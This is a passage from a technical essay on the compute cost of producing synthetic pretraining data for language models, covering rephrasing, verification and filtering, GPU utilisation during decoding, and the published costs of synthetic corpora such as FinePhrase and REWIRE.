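The model family mattered too. Averaged over the four new prompts, models trained on text from Hugging Face's own SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, scored 16.55, while those trained on text from Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size scored 14.49. SmolLM2's developers had included rewriting tasks in its fine-tuning, which may explain much of the gap. SmolLM2's output was also messier but more varied. In a sample of 1,000 word problems, every text from Qwen 3 had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. In a sample of 10,000, 7,619 of Qwen 3's texts began with the same word, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. The researchers conclude that variety helps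 the trained model more than strict adherence to the format.

Mixing rewrites with high-quality text can make up for poor source pages. Tutorials made from low-quality pages scored 9.63 when the other half of the training text was also low-quality, and 12.99 when it was high-quality. The second score is higher than the 11.82 from training on the high-quality pages alone, so rephrasing can turn pages that a filter would discard into useful text. Tutorials made from high-quality pages scored higher still, at 14.30.

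Scores on these benchmarks may depend on the format of the training data. Table rewrites raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test with questions about a passage, by almost 19 points over DCLM, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. A small model can impose a question-and-answer format as well as a large one, so benchmarks that favor this format might not show any other benefit of a large generator.

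Measuring prediction error on ordinary text avoids most of this problem. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used this measure to compare Llama 3 generators of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with a trained model of 1 billion. Text from the 8-billion-parameter generator was consistently better than text from the 3-billion one, which puts the minimum generator size higher than the other two studies do. The 70-billion-parameter generator was no better than the 8-billion one for questions and answers, and consistently worse for rewrites in polished prose. The three studies used different prompts and measures, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but none of them found a reason to use 70 billion parameters. For a trained model with 13 billion active parameters, ρ is 0.05 with a generator of 1 billion parameters, 0.15 with 3 billion and 0.41 with 8 billion.

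### Where the content comes from

Rephrasing works with a small generator because the source supplies the content. A model that rewrites a page about the founding of Saint Petersburg doesn't need the year stored in its weights, since the year is in its prompt. It has to follow the instruction and reproduce the facts correctly, which fairly small models can learn to do.

DatologyAI tested how much a large generator's own knowledge adds by comparing two kinds of synthetic text. One was Cosmopedia, textbook-style material on given topics written by Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. The other was plain summaries of web pages, written by a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. Training on either gave a score of about 47%, probably because both contain more information per token than ordinary web pages. A textbook section on the laws of motion is also, in effect, a summary of what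 the generator's training data contained on the subject.

More demanding rewriting needs a larger generator. The Guided Rewrite prompt, which has the generator plan before it writes, was the exception in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, with a score that rose from 13.29 with 270 million parameters to 13.72 with 1 billion and 14.58 with 4 billion. The prompt comes from REWIRE, an earlier project that used a 70-billion-parameter model and argued that rewriting required a large one. A 4-billion-parameter generator seems to be enough for a clear gain, although the score is still lower than for the simpler word problems from a 1-billion-parameter generator.

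Small generators are less likely to be enough when the source doesn't contain the answer. A small model that writes from memory knows fewer facts than a large one and invents more. For a difficult proof, the source may state the problem but not the steps, and one wrong step can make the rest worthless. Generated code also has to run. *BeyondWeb* notes that larger generators probably have an advantage in knowledge and reasoning, and that the plateau at 3 billion parameters may not hold on harder benchmarks.

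### Many attempts by a weaker model

When answers can be checked, a small model can partly make up for its mistakes by making more attempts. Around 2024, developers usually generated solutions to mathematics problems with the strongest model available. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini et al., 2024) argued that the experiments supporting this practice had compared models using equal numbers of solutions rather than equal compute. If solutions are about equally long, a 9-billion-parameter model can write three with the compute a 27-billion-parameter model needs for one.

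The generator enters the ratio formula as its size divided by its yield. The smaller model uses less compute per correct solution as long as its yield is more than a third of the larger model's.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with two Gemma 2 models of those sizes, mainly on MATH, a set of competition problems. For the same compute, the small model wrote 3 solutions per problem and the large one wrote 1 at the lower budget, and they wrote 30 and 10 at the higher budget. The researchers kept every solution whose final answer matched the answer key. At the lower budget, the small model solved 11% more problems at least once and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. At the higher budget, the figures were 6% and 125%. Each distinct correct solution from the small model therefore took about half as much compute. However, human judges found a 7% higher rate of faulty reasoning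 among the small model's solutions that reached the right answer.

They then fine-tuned three models on each set of solutions. Fine-tuning is a shorter training stage after pretraining, so the results apply to pretraining data only by analogy. All three models improved more from the small model's solutions, including the 27-billion-parameter model, which had written the other set. The relative gains on MATH ranged from 2% to 6%. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, whose sizes are not public, the researchers matched prices instead of FLOP. Flash could write 35 solutions for the price of one from Pro, and its solutions gave relative gains of 11% to 32%. This comparison is at equal price, and Google's prices may not be proportional to compute.

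The argument for the smaller model depends on having an answer key to check solutions against. Without any checking, more than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma models were wrong, and the larger model's data was slightly better. It was also slightly better when a language model checked the solutions. For Gemini, Flash's data was better in both cases. Results for code were mixed. When both Gemma models wrote the same number of solutions, the larger model's data was better, which explains why developers had preferred it.

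More attempts can't help much if the small model almost never succeeds. Suppose it solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and the larger model solves it once in 20. The small model then has a 3% chance of solving the problem in 30 attempts, while the larger one has a 40% chance in ten. The problems developers most want solved are often ones the small model almost never solves.

Later experiments have not settled which generators are best for reasoning data. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) trained several models on reasoning from many different generators and found that neither the generator's size nor its skill reliably predicted how much the trained models benefited. QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, often did better than generators with 235 and 671 billion, but a skilled 4-billion-parameter generator could be ineffective for a 14-billion-parameter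 model. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), however, compared three generators on the same set of problems and found that the strongest, a version of DeepSeek-R1, gave the best results and QwQ-32B gave the worst.

The disagreement matters less for compute than the parameter counts suggest. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so generating a token with it takes only slightly more FLOP than with QwQ-32B. Neither experiment gave the generators equal compute, so neither directly tests Bansal and colleagues' claim.

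*When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compared ways of using a fixed number of training examples in mathematics and physics. A new real question was generally worth more than another answer to an old one, because a model soon stops learning anything new from extra answers to the same few questions. When no new real questions were available, adding answers to the existing ones worked better than adding questions that a model had derived from them. A weak generator with a large sampling budget therefore still needs a large supply of real questions.

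### When no stronger teacher exists

The generators in the rephrasing experiments had few parameters, but they were capable compared with the models trained on their output. SmolLM2, the generator in the Hugging Face comparison, was trained on 11 trillion tokens, while the 1.2-billion-parameter models were trained on 21 billion. Training the generator took about 700 times as many FLOP. Some of the gain could therefore be distillation, in which the rewrites transfer knowledge from a much better-trained model. A developer of a frontier model has no better-trained model to distill from, so any gain from distillation would disappear.

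Roberts and colleagues tested how far a trained model can surpass its rewriter. Their largest model, with 22 billion parameters, trained partly on text rewritten by SmolLM2 and used far less compute than SmolLM2's own training. It still predicted text better than SmolLM2 did on 10 of 16 collections, such as Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. A model of the same size trained without rewrites did so on only 6. SmolLM2 stayed well ahead on code, which had made up more of its own training data. The trained model was evidently not limited to the rewriter's ability, and because the rewriter was much smaller than the trained model, ρ was only about 0.05.

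Their second experiment comes closer to the frontier case. They limited the organic text to 5 billion tokens and trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on a single pass through the same text. To teach it to follow instructions, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 documents that a much stronger model, GLM-5.2, had rewritten. The rewriter then rewrote all 5 billion tokens. They compared training on mixtures of rewrites and originals with training on repeated originals, and counted the compute for rewriting toward each run's total.

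At every size, the best mixture beat the best result from repetition. Repetition began to hurt results after about three passes, while extra compute remained useful with the mixtures. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites grew from 13% at a budget of three passes to 71% at 24. Rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but for general question answering, repetition was better up to a budget of six passes.

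The experiment still used a stronger teacher, GLM-5.2, to supply the examples of rewriting. Those examples totaled only 7 million tokens, enough to teach a style but too few to pass on much knowledge of the world. Roberts and colleagues left the compute for pretraining the rewriter out of their budgets. That compute equals one pass over the text, so including it would add a third to the smallest budget and about 4% to the largest.

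In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used no text from a teacher model. They searched a web corpus for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it, and trained a model to write the second document when given the first. The search used an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers that can be compared to find similar documents. But the generator had pretrained only on the same corpus, and it needed no human-written prompts. It then generated new documents from the old ones, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on both. In the largest test, with 50 billion distinct organic tokens and a trillion training tokens, this beat repeating the organic text 20 times. It also closed a significant part of the gap to a model with access to 20 times as much organic text. The models in these comparisons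 trained on the same number of tokens, so generating the documents took additional compute.

Such results are consistent with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under the theorem, processing a dataset cannot add information about its source, so a generator can't supply information about the world that its training corpus didn't already determine. But the theorem doesn't fix how much of that information a model of limited size learns in training. Two documents can together imply a connection that neither states, and a model trained on them separately may miss it. Generating text that states the connection uses compute to make existing information easier to learn.

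*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* gives further reasons to think that the gains from rephrasing are more than distillation. If the gains came only from the generator's superior knowledge, they should shrink as the trained model gets better, but they grew when the trained model was made five times larger and the same 8-billion-parameter generator was used. However, the larger model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the generator was still much more capable. The paper also cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B recalled more facts from a small set of documents after training on its own rephrasings of them.

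Text that a model generates without any source seems to have a different effect. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and Baraniuk (2026) had models write with no prompt, then fine-tuned them on the output. The models improved, and their own text helped them more than text from stronger models of other families. The researchers propose that this training strengthens abilities the model already has. That might be useful, but it doesn't replace missing organic text.

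Evidence from distillation, which trains a model on a teacher's next-token probabilities, also suggests that the teacher need not be stronger. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), models learned from teachers that were smaller than them or had trained on less text. For Mistral's small models in *Ministral 3* (2026), the mid-sized Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher during pretraining than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, but Medium 3 was better in the later training stages.

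At the extreme, a model can learn from data with no human source. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator writes small computer programs, and a second model trains on the byte sequences they output. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator for programs that are neither too easy nor too hard for the learner. The learner's prediction error on natural text, which it has never seen, falls predictably as compute increases. Such programs can teach general patterns but not facts about the world, such as who founded Saint Petersburg.

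For a frontier developer, rephrasing can still take relatively little compute, since the rewriter can be far smaller than the model being trained. Generating hard reasoning takes more, because the best available generator may be about as large as the model being trained. If the two are the same size, ρ is two thirds for rewriting and would be 7.3 for the reasoning generator in the earlier example. Most of that generator's compute would go into text that is never used for training, since ρ would be at most 0.5 if the developer could keep all of the reasoning and all of the output.

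## What filtering and verification add

Few developers train on everything a generator writes. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which prepares text for a later stage of training, compares generated samples with published answers where these exist. It also runs code, has language models grade the samples, and checks whether several attempts at the same problem agree. Samples that pass go into the training mixture. The pipeline tries to repair some of the others and drops those that still fail after a fixed number of retries.

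Checking raises ρ because the checkers use compute and because the generator has already used compute on every rejected sample. The compute needed for a check varies by a factor of more than a million, depending on the type of check. The table lists rough figures per token of candidate text, next to the 78 billion FLOP it takes to train a model with 13 billion active parameters on one token. The checkers listed are examples, and real ones vary in size.

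| Check | Example | FLOP per candidate token | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication | Short programs | Under 10,000 | Negligible |
| Small classifier | 68 million parameters | 0.14 billion | 0.2% |
| Embedding comparison | 85 million parameters | 0.17 billion | 0.2% |
| Reward model | 8 billion parameters, reads only the output | 16 billion | 21% |
| Language model as judge | 8 billion parameters, reads source and output, then reasons at the same length as the output | 48 billion | 62% |
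| Running code | One second on one processor core for a 500-token program | Up to 0.2 billion | Up to 0.3% |

### Rules, duplicates and small classifiers

The checks that use the least compute are short programs that keep or drop each text according to simple rules. The rules behind C4 and FineWeb, two open web corpora, remove pages that are in the wrong language or fail basic tests of punctuation or repetition. Similar rules catch generated text that breaks off mid-sentence, gets stuck in a loop or opens with a remark to the user. These programs run on CPUs, so they don't take up accelerator chips that training could use.

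Deduplication is only slightly more work. A program turns short runs of words into numeric fingerprints and removes documents that share too many of them with another document. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open-model project, deduplicated 152 public datasets, which removed 2.13 trillion of 25.25 trillion tokens, or about 8%. Marin then removed another 13.66 billion tokens in documents that shared an exact run of 13 words with a benchmark. This step is less reliable for synthetic text because exact matching won't find a test question that the generator has memorized and paraphrased.

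A small classifier takes in a text and returns a probability, for example that the text is educational. It learns from samples labeled by people or a larger model. The simplest kind, such as FastText, represents each word or short phrase as a list of numbers and averages these lists across the text, which takes at most a few thousand FLOP per token. Small transformers need far more compute, but they take context into account.

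Developers can save most of the classifier's compute by running a rule first. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used to find dangerous biology cleared 91.58% of pretraining documents without the classifier. In the dataset for the final training stage, the keywords alone would have removed 9.36% of documents, while the keywords and classifier together removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. The whole filtering job took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

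Their figure of 0.83% of training compute is for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and equals about 0.34 billion FLOP per training token. The same filter takes a smaller share of training compute when the trained model is larger. Marin's largest model has 23 billion active parameters and finished training on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026 (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). That run took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same filtering would have added about 0.25%. Running a 68-million-parameter classifier over all 25.25 trillion tokens of Marin's raw data would add 0.14%, while having an 8-billion-parameter model read all of it once would add 16%.

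Strict filtering wastes more compute on synthetic text than on web pages. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues) reports that the model-based filtering behind the web corpora FineWeb-Edu and DCLM removed 90% of the data. Rejecting a web page wastes little more than its download, but a rejected rewrite takes as much compute to generate as one that passes. If a developer kept only the best 10% of the text from a 3-billion-parameter rephraser, ρ would rise from 0.15 to 1.5 for a trained model with 13 billion active parameters. It makes more sense to filter the source pages that strictly before rewriting them.

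Good filtering can save a lot of training compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of the public designs and corpora of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. At the largest budget, the newer corpora raised compute efficiency 12-fold and the newer designs raised it 3.7-fold. The runs were small, the benchmarks were fairly easy, and some of the gain from newer corpora came from broader crawls rather than better filtering. Still, a filter that adds less than 1% to the training compute saves compute overall if it raises efficiency by just 1%.

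### Embeddings, reward models and judges

A developer can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole documents, to find rewrites that have drifted from their source or nearly duplicate other rewrites. Producing the embeddings takes nearly all the compute, since comparing two lists of 768 numbers takes only about 1,500 FLOP, however long the documents are. The check misses small but important errors. For example, changing the founding date of Saint Petersburg from 1703 to 1730 would barely affect the embedding.

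Embeddings can also help a developer select text by how much it would teach the model. The direct method calculates how training on a document would change the model's error on a set of target texts. This takes a forward and a backward pass, so scoring a candidate takes as much compute as training on it. Scoring two candidates for each one used would take twice as much compute as the training. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) avoids this by calculating scores only for documents the model is already training on, then fitting a linear formula that predicts the scores of other documents from their embeddings.

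That reduces the overhead to about 5.6% of training FLOP, not counting the embeddings, which the developer computes once for the whole corpus. Fan and Jaggi tested the method on organic web text with models of 124 million and 720 million parameters, and it beat random sampling and several other selection methods. It's unclear whether the method would work as well on synthetic text. A high score means only that a document would probably reduce the error on the target texts, not that the document is correct.

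A reward model is a language model that returns a score instead of text. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people or another model have marked the better one. Its scores work well for ranking answers. If a developer generates eight answers to each question and keeps only the highest-scoring one, the yield is one eighth even when all eight are good.

A language model can also act as a judge. It takes in written criteria, the candidate and often the source, and returns a verdict. This is the most flexible check, since a developer can change the criteria without training a new model. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that checks generated fine-tuning data for invented claims and records a reason for each rejection. Judges use a lot of compute because they are usually large, have to process the source again to check a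 rewrite against it, and often generate reasoning before giving a verdict.

### Running code and checking proofs

An ordinary program can check some kinds of text. For a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, it only has to compare the answer with the answer key. For code, it runs a set of tests and lists the ones the code passes.

A processor core can perform at most about 10^11 FLOP per second, so a 500-token program would have to run for about a minute to use as many FLOP as a 3-billion-parameter rephraser uses to write a text of that length. Developers care more about processor time and isolating untrusted code than about FLOP. The programs also need tests. If the generator writes them and they are as long as the program, it has to write twice as many tokens. A mistake in a test can make the pipeline reject a correct program.

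A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and a proof, both in a formal language, and tests every step against fixed logical rules. If it accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms. But the statement may differ from the problem the developer meant to pose, especially if a model translated it from ordinary mathematical prose.

Checking a proof usually takes little compute compared with finding one, so verified proofs can still take a lot of compute to produce. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, each accepted proof requires 1,000 attempts on average, even with a reliable checker that uses no compute.

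### What rejected text costs

Rejection sampling generates candidates and keeps only those that pass a check. Each kept token therefore takes the compute for writing and checking $1/y$ candidate tokens, where the yield $y$ is the fraction of candidate tokens kept. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter generator reads one token for each token it writes, which takes 32 billion FLOP per token written. Having a judge of the same size read the source and the candidate takes another 32 billion. If 25% of the text passes, each kept token takes 256 billion FLOP, half for writing and half for checking. The table compares this with some alternatives, again for a trained model with 13 billion active parameters and a single training pass.

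| Arrangement | Writing, billion FLOP per kept token | Checking | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks, all text kept | 32 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Judge reads source and candidate, 25% pass | 128 | 128 | 3.3 |
| Judge also reasons at the length of the candidate, 25% pass | 128 | 192 | 4.1 |
| Small classifier rejects half before the judge, 25% pass overall | 128 | 65 | 2.5 |
| Small classifier replaces the judge, 25% pass | 128 | 1 | 1.7 |
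| Judge reads source and candidate, 50% pass | 64 | 64 | 1.6 |

With the judge and a 25% pass rate, ρ is eight times as high as without checks, with a factor of four from rejection and a factor of two from the judge. If the judge also reasons, checking takes more compute than writing. More generally, a judge that is as large as the generator and reads both its input and the output it kept uses more compute than the generator whenever it writes more reasoning than the generator discarded. A judge that rereads the text for each of three separate verdicts would also use more.

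Replacing the judge with a small classifier saves almost exactly as much compute as doubling the pass rate. Even if checking took no compute, ρ would be 1.6 at a pass rate of 25%, because the generator has to write four tokens for each one that passes. Once the judge uses little compute, the only large savings left come from a better prompt, better source pages, or a smaller or more reliable generator. Yu and Xiong train their generator to be more reliable by rewarding it for faithful rewrites.

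A limit on retries, like the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, can save a lot of compute when some problems are much harder than others. Suppose half the problems have a 50% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 1% chance. Without a limit, solving all of them takes an average of 51 attempts per problem. With a limit of four attempts per problem, the average is about six attempts per accepted solution. But the pipeline then fails to solve 96% of the hard problems, which are probably the ones the developer most wanted solved.

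### Generative Curation

The most promising way to reduce the compute used for judging is to have a large model judge a sample and then train small models to copy its decisions. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) applies this to raw web pages. Web pipelines normally use one set of rules to extract the text from a page's HTML, and other rules and classifiers to decide whether to keep it. Generative Curation replaces both steps with a language model that follows a written description of useful training data and either turns the HTML into clean text or discards the page.

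Applied to the same Common Crawl pages, the method yielded about 30% more tokens than Nemotron-CC's pipeline and 13.5 times the number that DCLM's kept. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on these tokens. On two sets of evaluations, the models had up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, than models trained on DCLM or Nemotron-CC data. The method therefore kept far more text than DCLM without lowering its quality, at least for models of these sizes.

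A large model would take too much compute to run over the whole web, so Liang trained a cascade of three small models to imitate it: a FastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model with 68 million. BERT models read a whole text at once and label it, without generating anything. The cascade agreed with the large model on 94.6% of filtering decisions, and using it lowered the best prediction error for the two larger trained models by a further 5.3% to 9.1%. The cascade gave better results than the large model, probably because it can process much more of the web, which leaves more distinct text to train on.

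The sizes of the models give a rough estimate of the savings. Processing a token with both transformers takes about 0.19 billion FLOP, while a curator with 8 billion parameters would take 16 billion to read it. HTML is much longer than the text it contains. If ten tokens of HTML must be processed for each token kept, the cascade needs at most 1.9 billion FLOP per kept token, or 2.4% of the compute for training a model with 13 billion active parameters. The 8-billion-parameter curator would need 176 billion to read the HTML and write out the text, more than twice as much as the training. The ten-to-one ratio and the curator's size are assumptions, but the cascade would use less compute by about the same factor for most plausible values.

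Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. The dataset is human writing that the cascade selected and extracted from web pages, so it isn't synthetic pretraining data. It reduces the need for synthetic data by recovering more human writing. Estimates by Villalobos and colleagues imply that Common Crawl contains 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens, which puts Atlantic-CC near the lower end of that range.

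Two other projects found that small models are good enough for this work. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the outputs of three teachers to do both extraction and cleaning. Its corpus improved the results of a 2.8-billion-parameter model by a relative 3.8% over the best alternative. *Pulpie* (Minhas and Nigam, 2026) presents a 210-million-parameter model for extraction alone, which labels every block of a page in a single pass. By the paper's own figures, cleaning a billion pages costs $7,900 with this model and $159,000 with Dripper, a 600-million-parameter model of about equal accuracy. Dripper costs about 20 times as much to run but is only about three times as large, so most of the saving must come from the design.

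The same approach could work for synthetic text, with a large judge labeling a few million rewrites and a small classifier learning from the labels. In the earlier example, this would cut ρ from 3.3 to 1.7. It is less certain that the classifier would be accurate enough, because recognizing a page full of advertisements is easier than detecting that a rewrite has reversed the result of an experiment.

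The text that passes can also have a fairly high error rate despite an agreement rate of 94.6%. Suppose the large model would keep 20% of pages, and the disagreements are evenly split between pages wrongly kept and pages wrongly dropped. Then the large model would have discarded 13.5% of the pages the cascade keeps. This hardly matters for web text, since most of those pages are probably borderline, but the same error rate in filtering solutions to mathematics problems could mean that about one in seven of the solutions kept is wrong.

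### What weak checks let through

Rules and quality classifiers mostly measure how a text is written, so fluent text with false content can pass. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined 158 documents from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted text. Before filtering, 69.6% were defective. FineWeb's filters kept 27 documents, and 23 of those (85.2%) were defective. The sample is too small to show that filtering raised the defective share, because the 95% confidence interval for the filtered documents, 67.5% to 94.1%, includes the original 69.6%. But there is no sign that the filters removed defective text more readily than sound text.

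Judges also make mistakes, which matter most when correct answers are rare. Suppose 35% of a generator's solutions are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 44.5% of all solutions, and 29% of those it accepts are wrong. On harder problems, where only 5% of solutions are right, the same judge accepts 23.5% of solutions, and 81% of those are wrong. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would think the filter had become stricter.

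Some errors harm training more than others. In the Hugging Face experiments, SmolLM2's messier rewrites generally made better training text than Qwen 3's. A strict check on bulk rephrasing might therefore use more compute than it is worth, and could also remove useful variety. However, those experiments used small models and general benchmarks, which might not detect a few thousand false facts spread across a corpus. Verification is easier to justify for mathematics and code, where a wrong step can make the whole example useless.

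Many kinds of text are hard to check for correctness. A judge model can compare a rewritten encyclopedia article with the original, but a textbook chapter generated without a source has no original. Neither does an explanation of why a war started, legal advice or a long argument. If the judge was trained on much the same text as the generator, it may make the same errors. Comparing several generated answers may not help either, because they can all contain the same mistake. Human reviewers can check only small samples, because reading a trillion tokens once at 250 words a minute would take about 50 million hours.

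## What published synthetic corpora cost to make

Developers pay for the hours their chips run, and generating text uses chips much less efficiently than training does. NVIDIA's H100, the chip behind most of the figures below, can do at most 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, or about 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. A job's utilisation is the share of that maximum it achieves. The training runs in *It's All Training* mostly reached between 13% and 30%. Generation usually reaches about 10%, according to the estimates below.

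The generation-to-training ratio ρ counts FLOP, so the same ratio in GPU time is

$$\rho_{\text{time}} = \rho \times \frac{\text{training utilisation}}{\text{generation utilisation}}$$

If training reaches 30% and generation 10%, a ρ of 0.15 turns into 0.45 in GPU time.

### Why decoding leaves chips waiting

During decoding, a dense model uses all its weights to generate each token, and the chip has to move those weights from memory to its arithmetic units. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. The H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. A chip that generated one text at a time would do arithmetic about 0.3% of the time and wait for weights the rest of the time.

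Batching remedies this by generating many texts in parallel, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. With $B$ texts in the batch, the arithmetic takes $2N_gB/F$ seconds, where $F$ is the chip's peak speed, and reading the weights takes $2N_g/W$ seconds, where $W$ is the number of bytes the chip reads per second. These times are equal when $B = F/W$, or about 300 texts, whatever the size of the model. Prefill rarely has this problem, because even a single 1,000-token document gives the chip 1,000 tokens to process with each reading of the weights.

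In practice, 300 texts are not enough. Each text has its own KV cache, the stored intermediate results for its earlier tokens, and the chip has to read that cache at every step too. Batching doesn't spread this work, since no other text can use the cache. If the cache takes $k$ bytes per token and each text has $c$ tokens in context, the time per step is at least

$$t_{\text{step}} \geq \max\left(\frac{2N_gB}{F},\ \frac{2N_g + Bkc}{W}\right)$$

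Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model stores 130 kilobytes of cache per token, which is typical for its size, and each text has 1,500 tokens in context. A batch of 300 texts then needs 58 gigabytes of cache. At each step, the chip reads the cache and the weights, about 75 gigabytes in total, which takes 22 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 5. The chip therefore generates at most 13,500 tokens per second and uses 22% of its peak arithmetic speed. A larger batch wouldn't fit, because the weights and cache fill nearly all of the H100's 80 gigabytes.

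Long reasoning makes generation much less efficient. With 16,000 tokens in context, each text needs about 2 gigabytes of cache, so only about 30 texts fit in memory. Each step still takes around 23 milliseconds but produces a tenth as many tokens, so GPU time per token rises tenfold. FLOP per token would rise by only perhaps half, because of the extra attention. For generators that reason at length, ρ can therefore greatly understate the GPU time required.

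### What Hugging Face measured

In its online guide to making FinePhrase, Hugging Face reports how fast 18 models running on H100s rewrite educational web pages as tutorials. The engineers planned 801 combinations of settings, mainly the batch size, the number of GPUs per copy of the model and the use of speculative decoding, and stopped any run that took longer than two hours. The table gives the best speeds for six of the models. The utilisation in the last column counts only the arithmetic for generating text, so the true figure, which includes processing the input pages, is higher.

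| Generator | Active parameters | Tokens written per second per H100 | Share of peak arithmetic used for writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.135 billion | 45,540 | 1.2% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 9,200 | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 8,086 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 6,443 | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 5 billion | 6,117 | 6.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | 1,724 | 9.4% |

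Gemma-3-27B has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest model but is only 26 times slower, probably because reading the cache and the software's fixed work at each step don't shrink in proportion to the weights. A utilisation of a few percent doesn't fit well with Hugging Face's description of small models in large batches as limited by arithmetic.

Switching from an 8-billion-parameter generator to a 4-billion-parameter one halves the FLOP but cuts GPU time by only 20%. Switching from 27 billion parameters to 8 billion cuts GPU time by 73%, slightly more than expected from the FLOP count.

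Sparse models need especially large batches. Different tokens in a batch use different experts, so the chip reads nearly all the experts at every step. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, has 24 times as many total parameters as active ones. At 16 bits, its batch would have to be 24 times as large as a dense model's, or about 7,000 texts, before arithmetic became the limit.

OpenAI stores most of the model's weights in about four bits instead of 16, which cuts that to about 1,800 and lets the whole model fit on one H100. But this leaves little memory for caches. On one GPU, Hugging Face had room to cache 45,520 tokens, enough for five texts of the maximum length. Splitting the model across two GPUs made room for 810,000 tokens, or 99 texts, and nearly doubled the speed per GPU, from 3,138 to 6,117 tokens per second. For 10 billion tokens, that cut the work from 885 GPU-hours to 454.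 The larger dense models gained almost nothing from such tuning, because the default settings already suited them.

Lower precision also helps dense models. At 8 bits, the chip reads half as many bytes of weights per step and has more room for caches, and the H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. The FLOP count stays the same, so ρ doesn't capture this saving either. Rounding can make a generator slightly worse, so a developer would have to test whether it lowers the quality of the text.

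### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding produces more than one token per step. A method that needs little compute guesses the next few tokens, and the generator checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first mistake. Checking five tokens takes hardly longer than writing one if the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory. vLLM (2025), the open-source project whose software Hugging Face and DatologyAI both use to run generators, reports that the method makes responses 1.5 to 3 times faster without changing the distribution of the output. Speculative decoding works best when the GPUs are not fully loaded.

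Speculative decoding suits rephrasing because rewrites repeat phrases from their source. Hugging Face's software guessed the next tokens without a second model, by finding the last few generated words in the source text and proposing whatever followed them. SmolLM2-135M accepted 72% to 84% of these guesses and generated five to six tokens per step, which raised its speed by 60%. For SmolLM2-1.7B, a related method that also searches the model's earlier output worked better, and the best settings overall made the model 1.75 times faster.

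Larger models usually accepted only about 20% to 30% of the guesses, probably because they paraphrase more freely. Their speed fell by 8% to 16% because checking and discarding wrong guesses took more time than the right ones saved. A developer running a large generator in full batches is usually better off without speculative decoding.

Speculative decoding always increases the FLOP count, because the generator also processes the draft tokens it rejects. SmolLM2-1.7B used more FLOPs per token with speculative decoding but still finished sooner.

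### The bills for seven corpora

Few developers publish how much compute they used to generate synthetic text, so the next table combines reported GPU-hours with estimates from the FLOP formula. The FLOP figures are all estimates, and they assume that the developer kept all the text and that the generator read one token for each token it wrote. The exceptions are FinePhrase and SYNTH, where published details allow a better count, and GLM-4.5, where the estimate covers only writing. The estimated GPU-hours assume 10% utilisation. To make the corpora comparable, ρ is calculated for a single training pass by a model with 13 billion active parameters.

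| Corpus | Synthetic tokens | Generator | H100-hours | FLOP | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | 25 billion | Mixtral 8x7B, about 13 billion active | Over 10,000 (reported) | 1.3 × 10^21 | 0.67 |
| REWIRE | 400 billion | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | About 352,000 (reported) | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.6 |
| FinePhrase | 486 billion | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | About 14,700 (reported) | 6.4 × 10^21 | 0.17 |
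| SYNTH | Almost 80 billion | Mostly 12 billion (partly assumed) | 6,145 (reported) | 2.5 × 10^21 | 0.40 |
| Nemotron-CC | About 2 trillion | 12 billion (assumed) | 270,000 (estimated) | 9.6 × 10^22 | 0.62 |
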